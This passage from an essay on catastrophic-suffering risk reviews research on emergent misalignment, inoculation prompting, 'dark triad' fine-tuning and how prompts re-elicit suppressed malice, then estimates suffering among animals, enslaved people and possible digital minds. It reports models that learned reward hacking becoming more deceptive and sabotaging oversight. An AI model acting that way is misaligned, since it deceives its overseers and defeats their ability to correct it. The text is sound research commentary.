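Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more skeptical. They reproduced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 using 6,000 pairs of good and bad financial answers. As few as 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared. They conclude that both misalignment and its repair are sensitive to superficial features of the data.

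If they are right, there is less reason to think that these models have become deeply hostile, but also less reason to trust quick repairs. One such repair, by Wang and colleagues, reduced GPT-4o's misaligned answers to 0.1% with just 120 examples of secure code.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, try to keep models from acquiring unwanted traits during training. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then remove it when they use the model. In a harmless demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

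They then tried this on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. In each case, an instruction describing the assistant as malicious removed nearly all of the broad misalignment, though the models still learned the narrow behavior. In the tests on insecure code, an irrelevant instruction didn't help, and neither did one that closely resembled an effective instruction but didn't mention the bad behavior.

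Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. The recorder solos are a particular problem for the small-target argument, because a developer who screened the data for harmful content would have found none. Training on popular tastes, as a control, did not cause misalignment.

Prompts can still bring out the trait after inoculation. Tan and colleagues got malicious answers from models inoculated against insecure code, in one case by instructing the model to write *secure* code. Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in inoculation and in two other methods, mixing good examples into the training data and training on good examples afterwards. With all three, models did better on standard tests, but misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

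In one experiment, 20% of the recipes in GPT-4o's training data were poisonous fish dishes and the rest were ordinary recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. In another experiment, models trained on insecure code still misbehaved on code-like prompts after being trained on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behavior when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the training instruction produced.

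### Dark traits from personality questionnaires

Psychologists call narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) the "dark triad". Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on answers to questionnaires that measure these traits. The training sets ranged from 36 items for Machiavellianism alone to about 140 for all three traits combined. For comparison, the researchers trained "light" models on the same items with the opposite answers.

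The models then answered a different questionnaire, which shared no items with the training data. Training for Machiavellianism raised the models' average psychopathy score from 2.16 to 3.86 out of 5, although it didn't target psychopathy. The light models scored lower on dark traits than the original models. Another scale measures inappropriate reactions to other people's feelings, such as joy at their pain, and a lower score means less empathy. The Machiavellian models averaged 2.39 on this scale, compared with 4.64 for the original models.

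The researchers also gave the models moral dilemmas and recorded how often they endorsed a harmful action. In some dilemmas, both utilitarian and duty-based ethics reject the harm. In others, the harm serves a greater good, so the two conflict.

| Training | Harm that both views reject | Harm for a greater good |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 22.3% | 49.6% |
| **All three dark traits** | 44.3% | 71.9% |
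| **Machiavellianism** | 54.0% | 71.2% |
| **Psychopathy** | 50.2% | 70.6% |
| **Narcissism** | 40.3% | 67.5% |

The light models make it unlikely that learning the answer format alone made the other models darker. But a model can answer questions like a psychopath without pursuing any goal, and the tests asked only for a number or a choice between two actions. Training also made the models worse at following instructions in general. Even the original models endorsed harm in more than a fifth of the clear-cut dilemmas, so this measure probably reflects mistakes as well as malice.

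### Why the Center on Long-Term Risk studies spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains why the Center, which is concerned with astronomical suffering, experiments on present-day language models. The Center's earlier experiments focused on suffering that AIs deliberately cause in conflicts, but it now also studies other motives for causing suffering, such as spite, sadism and punitiveness.

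If an AI ends up with bad goals, the Center would rather it be indifferent to people than malicious. An indifferent AI might destroy everything of value, but a sadistic one could do something significantly worse. Like the fail-safe measures Gloor proposed, preventing malicious traits could therefore reduce the risk of outcomes worse than extinction, even if it did nothing to prevent extinction.

Personas are a promising place to intervene because their traits occur together. Developers can't train a model on every situation it will encounter, but they may be able to give it a character that behaves well in new ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* acknowledges several ways this could fail. A very strong optimizer's behavior might depend entirely on its goals and beliefs rather than its personality. Future AIs might also have characters unlike any human's.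 Although training easily brings out characters a model has already learned, adding a new one robustly seems difficult.

One reader of that essay suggested looking for a "chill persona" that doesn't care too much about maximizing anything. This would make mild optimization a character trait rather than a formal rule for choosing actions. However, a little further training might replace the chill persona with a different one.

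### From malicious answers to suffering at scale

To cause a severe outcome, an AI would have to keep a malicious aim for a long time, plan how to achieve it and control enough resources to do so. The experiments provide some evidence about whether such an aim would last. A small amount of training can suppress malicious behavior, but the right prompt can bring it back thousands of training examples later.

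These experiments provide much less evidence about planning, because most of the tests were single questions. The closest evidence comes from studies of cheating. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarizes a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which emergent misalignment appeared under realistic conditions. Standard safety training made the model behave well in chats, but the model stayed misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. Wang and colleagues found that models which had learned to cheat on real coding problems were not broadly malicious, but did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Hiding something from an overseer still requires far less planning than organizing a civilization around suffering.

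Even so, the results weaken the small-target argument. Yudkowsky hoped that no design close to a useful AI would lead to an outcome worse than extinction. But a bug, 36 questionnaire items or some odd musical tastes seem to be enough to give an AI that has learned from human writing a malicious character.

The results also weaken the case for limiting search as a safeguard. A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, and designers might well use a language model to supply one. Suppose they unknowingly used the version of GPT-4o that gave malicious answers 15% of the time. With *q* at one tenth, the quantilizer could give malicious answers every time if its proxy happened to favor them. Training less wouldn't reliably prevent this either, since some of these changes took very little training.

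The same results can make resource caps look more important. Suppose the 0.1% chance of torment in the first section's AI project is a 1% chance that the AI acquires a malicious aim multiplied by a 10% chance that it could then achieve that aim on a cosmic scale. If a resource cap stops such an AI 99 times out of 100, the chance of torment falls to 0.001%, whether the malice came from a flipped sign or a bad dataset. Releasing an engineered disease takes few resources, so the same cap might only halve the chance of extinction, from 10% to 5%. The hopeful claim would then hold for resource caps even if malicious aims were common.

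The cap would have to apply to all copies of the AI combined, because developers run many copies of the same model, and every copy would have any trait the model acquired in training.

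## Records and estimates of suffering without vast resources

Earth already contains a great deal of suffering, and most of it was nobody's goal. The largest cases on record are among wild animals, farmed animals, and people living under slavery or totalitarian rule. The small-target argument, however, treats suffering as something an agent has to build and maintain.

### Wild animals

Wild animals are by far the most numerous. Corey Callaghan and colleagues estimated in 2021 that there are about 50 billion wild birds. In 2022, Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that there are roughly 2 × 10^16 ants, and there may be around 10^19 insects and other arthropods in total. Animals have existed for more than 500 million years. No one knows how many of them can suffer. Most researchers who study the question think that birds and mammals can, and many would add fish, but insects are much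 more doubtful.

Natural selection produced the capacity for pain, and reproduction keeps creating animals that have it. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season. In a stable population, an average of two offspring per pair survive to breed, so nearly all the others die young, from hunger, disease or predators. How bad this is depends heavily on whether a fish larva a few days old feels anything.

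The animal populations sustain themselves by reproducing, without help from any agent. They live off plants that capture less than a thousandth of the sunlight reaching Earth.

### Farmed animals

People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. About 30 billion are alive at any one time, along with roughly 100 billion farmed fish, though estimates for fish differ several-fold. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimates that roughly three quarters of the land animals live in factory farms. Factory farming in its present form is about 75 years old.

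Demand for cheap meat produced factory farming, and competition between producers sustains it. The online essay *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* treats it as a model of the harm an indifferent AI might do in pursuit of efficiency.

Breeders who selected chickens for fast growth unintentionally produced many that walked poorly, because the birds' legs couldn't keep up with the growth. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) gave the same feed to chickens from lines bred in 1957, 1978 and 2005. At 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams. When Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) checked 51,000 British meat chickens shortly before slaughter, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk.

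### Slavery and totalitarian rule

Between the 16th and 19th centuries, slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas. Almost 4 million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860. Slavery has continued since its legal abolition. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 50 million people were in modern slavery in 2021, including 22 million in forced marriages.

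The Soviet Gulag held around 18 million people in total between 1930 and 1953. One family has ruled North Korea, a country of about 26 million people, since 1948. A UN inquiry estimated in 2014 that the country's political prison camps held 80,000 to 120,000 people.

Planters wanted profit, and Stalin's government wanted labor and obedience. Some overseers and guards enjoyed cruelty, but neither system depended on that enjoyment. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who was racing other Spaniards to conquer the Aztecs and used torture because it worked.

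These systems were expensive to maintain because their victims resisted. Slaveholders needed patrols and fugitive slave laws, and dictators needed informers. Enslaved people in what is now Haiti overthrew their masters, and American slavery ended in a civil war. According to the essay, an AI would lack the empathy, fatigue and mortality that have limited human tyrants.

Farming chickens is cheap partly because they have never organized to resist it. A worker program that could suffer but could not refuse work would be in much the same position.

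### Was this mild optimization?

On one view, these cases show that mild optimization does not protect against large-scale suffering. No agent searched for suffering or picked the highest-scoring option from everything possible. Farmers mostly copied other farmers, and evolution has no foresight and keeps whatever reproduces slightly better. Even the goals were modest, since a person can eat only so much chicken, but eight billion people together create a very large demand.

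The opposing view is that evolution and markets are strong optimizers whose strength is spread over many actors and long periods. The chicken weights allow a rough check of this view. If weights in the 1957 flock had a standard deviation of 100 grams and breeders kept only the heaviest tenth of each generation, the birds they kept would average about 175 grams above the flock. If their chicks inherited 40% of that advantage, the flock's average weight would rise by about 70 grams per generation and go from 905 to 4,202 grams in about 47 generations.

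The spread of weights and the inheritance figure are invented, but the real change took 48 years, and chickens can breed within a year. In the imagined flock, a bird of 4,202 grams would be 33 standard deviations above average. A quantilizer choosing once from the 1957 birds would have almost no chance of finding one. A breeder who makes a mild choice every year reaches that weight within a working lifetime. Quantilizers have the same weakness when they make many decisions in a row, because mild choices add up.

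Cotton is a harder case because scholars disagree about why picking rates rose. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode (2008) found that the amount an enslaved worker picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, which they attribute to better varieties of cotton. The historian Edward Baptist attributes the increase to torture, with overseers weighing each day's picking and whipping those who fell short. If Baptist is right, planters were in effect adjusting the suffering to raise output, whereas Olmstead and Rhode's explanation implies that most of the optimization went into improving the cotton plant.

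The second view fits the case of the chickens better, and probably evolution too, but it doesn't fully support the hopeful claim. Slavery existed for thousands of years before modern markets, so it didn't require strong optimization, even if competition later increased its scale. A limit on each individual decision would have changed little in any of these cases, but a limit on resources would have changed more, since farms with fewer barns would have held fewer chickens.

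### Worse than never existing?

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature, because most animals die soon after birth. In 2019, Ng and Zach Groff found an error in the mathematics and withdrew the conclusion, leaving open whether suffering or enjoyment is greater. The philosopher Oscar Horta still thinks suffering predominates. Heather Browning and Walter Veit disagree, arguing that writers on the subject have focused on painful deaths and neglected the ordinary pleasures of being alive.

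Opinions on whether farm animals' lives are worth living vary by species. The agricultural economist Bailey Norwood scored the lives of beef cattle well above zero and those of caged hens below it. The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen argued that pigs benefit from the demand for bacon more than anyone. This older defense of meat-eating holds that farming does animals a favor by bringing them into existence, which is true only if their lives are worth living.

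Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, wrote that he often regretted his existence and believed he would have killed himself without the hope of freedom. In 1856 Margaret Garner killed her small daughter rather than let slave catchers return the child to slavery. Most enslaved people did not choose death, and many found meaning in family and religion. But if hope helped make life bearable, evidence from regimes that people could hope to outlive may understate how bad life would be under a permanent one.

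Some moral views give more weight to the worst suffering than to average welfare. Sotala and Gloor describe an intuition that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering as severe as torture. Anyone who accepts it could judge all three cases worse than an empty world without deciding whether the typical chicken or sparrow has a good life.

### How many minds could existing chips run?

Artificial minds might add to these populations without any new resources. Dividing the computing power that exists by the amount one brain needs gives a rough estimate of how many there could be.

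The first estimate comes from a 2020 report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. Carlsmith compared several methods, such as counting the signals that pass between neurons and scaling up from computer models of the retina, which gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s (basic arithmetic operations per second). He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%.

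The second number is based on *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The database measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 8-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold about 20 million of these units by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

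The total has grown a lot since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch's finding that more than 60 very large sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million units in July 2026, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million units, though the figure is approximate because some of those sites were still under construction. It fits the trend in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li), which reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 20 million units at the end of 2025 would become about 48 million by December 2026.

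Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides another check on the conversion to FLOP/s. It lists 27,000 racks of one recent Nvidia system and 21,000 of another, with a combined peak of about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 4-bit precision. These racks made up roughly 40% of world supply at the end of 2025, so the total was about 10^23 FLOP/s. Chips generally run about half as fast at 8 bits, which gives 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, close to the 4 × 10^22 that 20 million H100s would provide.

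Forty-four million units come to about 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Dividing by Carlsmith's figures gives these results:

| Computing power per brain | Human-sized minds | Farmed animals per mind | Chicken-sized minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^17 FLOP/s** | 880,000 | 150,000 | 340 million |
| **10^15 FLOP/s** | 88 million | 1,500 | 34 billion |
| **10^13 FLOP/s** | 8.8 billion | 15 | 3.4 trillion |

The third column uses the total of about 130 billion farmed land animals and fish alive at one time. The last column assumes that computing needs are proportional to neuron count. A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so one human-sized mind would use as much computing power as 390 chicken-sized ones. On the middle estimate, existing AI chips could then run about as many chicken-sized minds as there are farmed land animals.

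That comparison assumes that someone has the software and uses every chip only to run it. Chips also run below their peak speeds in practice. When Epoch AI fitted its model to measured speeds for one language model, the chips achieved about 65% of their peak computing speed and 30% of their peak speed for moving data. Simulated brains might be limited mainly by data movement, so the true counts could be several times lower. This correction is small compared with the range of estimates of the brain's computing power, which differ by a factor of 10,000.

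Counting conversations instead of brains gives a similar number. Epoch AI estimated that the same Nvidia racks, running a large open model, could produce 500 million to 20 billion tokens (word fragments) of output per second, depending on how much text the model has to read first. At Epoch's assumed minimum of 35 tokens per second for each user, the racks could serve 14 million to 570 million conversations at once. The middle brain estimate for the same hardware is about 16 million minds. A conversation may not be the right unit, however, because a single copy of a model handles many conversations in parallel.

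### The distance to cosmic populations

Eighty-eight million minds is an enormous population to mistreat, but one star might support 10^25, about 10^17 times as many, and s-risk scenarios often span tens of millions of galaxies.

The inefficiency of today's chips explains very little of this gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, for an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 550 watts per human-sized mind on the middle estimate. Each mind powered by the star would need to run on 38 watts, which is only about 15 times less.

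Energy accounts for almost all the rest. AI chips draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The Sun gives off nearly 10^16 times as much. Better chips or software would therefore not be enough to create a cosmic population, and an AI limited to one planet's energy supply could not get close.

### Could such programs suffer?

Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks, which may have little to do with feeling anything. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska et al., 2024) contrasts two positions. The first is that what a thing is made of doesn't matter, so silicon could support consciousness as well as neurons do. The second is that only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness depends on metabolism or on particular structures in cells.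 If the second is right, every number in the table above is irrelevant to suffering.

Fernandez and colleagues lean toward the first position and consider what happens if society gets the answer wrong. They think the worst possibility is that AIs are conscious and people believe they aren't. The resulting suffering might exceed even that of animals in farming and research. If people make the opposite mistake, they might sacrifice the interests of humans and animals for machines that feel nothing.

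Two surveys published in 2025 collected estimates of when AIs might have subjective experience. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues questioned 582 AI researchers, whose median answers were a 25% chance by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AIs would never have such experience, while the median member of the American public gave 25%.

Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 specialists in digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that they would exist by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Respondents also expected that within a decade of the first digital mind, the combined capacity for welfare of all digital minds would match that of a billion humans.

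People who take digital minds seriously are more likely to join a survey like the second one, and neither group has a reliable test for consciousness. A digital mind could also have subjective experience without suffering, because its life might be pleasant or it might feel nothing good or bad. But if there is a 10% chance that such programs would suffer, the expected number of sufferers falls by a factor of ten, which matters less than the choice between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

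### What each cap would rule out

The same conversion gives the number of minds a given resource cap would permit. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest known AI data center, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The American grid supplies about 500 gigawatts on average, enough to power about 450 million H100-equivalents at today's efficiency. The sunlight that reaches Earth could power about 1.6 × 10^14 at that efficiency.

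| Cap | Minds at 10^17 FLOP/s | Minds at 10^15 | Minds at 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One data center** | 30,000 | 3 million | 300 million |
| **One country's grid (US)** | 9 million | 900 million | 90 billion |
| **One planet's sunlight** | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^16 |

A cap of one data center would rule out the worker galaxy and any other cosmic outcome, but on the middle estimate it would still allow nearly as many sufferers as there were enslaved people in the United States in 1860. The cap would also loosen as the largest data centers grow. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million units by January 2028, which would allow more than twice as many minds.

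How long the suffering lasts also matters. About 117 billion people have been born. If they lived for 30 years on average, humans have lived about 3.5 trillion years in total. Three million minds in one data center would take more than a million years to live through as much, and 900 million minds on the American grid would take about 4,000. Running the minds faster wouldn't change this, because each would use more computing power, so fewer could run at once.

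A national cap therefore allows an atrocity larger than any in human history, though the atrocity would probably take centuries or millennia to reach an astronomical scale. The cap would also have to cover the right countries. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so a cap that only the United States observed would leave out more than a quarter of that computing power.

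Even a cap of one planet would allow suffering on a very large scale. Computers using all of Earth's sunlight could run 3 × 10^14 minds, which would together live through 3.5 trillion years in about four days. Compared with human history, that could easily be an s-risk. It looks smaller if the comparison includes animals. If 10 trillion fish have been alive at any time over the past 400 million years, and a year of a fish's suffering counts as much as a year of a digital mind's, the computers would need about 13 million years to match that total. They would need far longer if insects count too.

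Collecting all that sunlight would require covering the oceans and the farmland. A cap at the world's present electricity supply, about 3.5 terawatts, would allow around 6 billion minds on the middle estimate, a little under the number of people now alive. The same cap would allow more minds as chips became more efficient, and at 38 watts per mind it would allow more than 90 billion.
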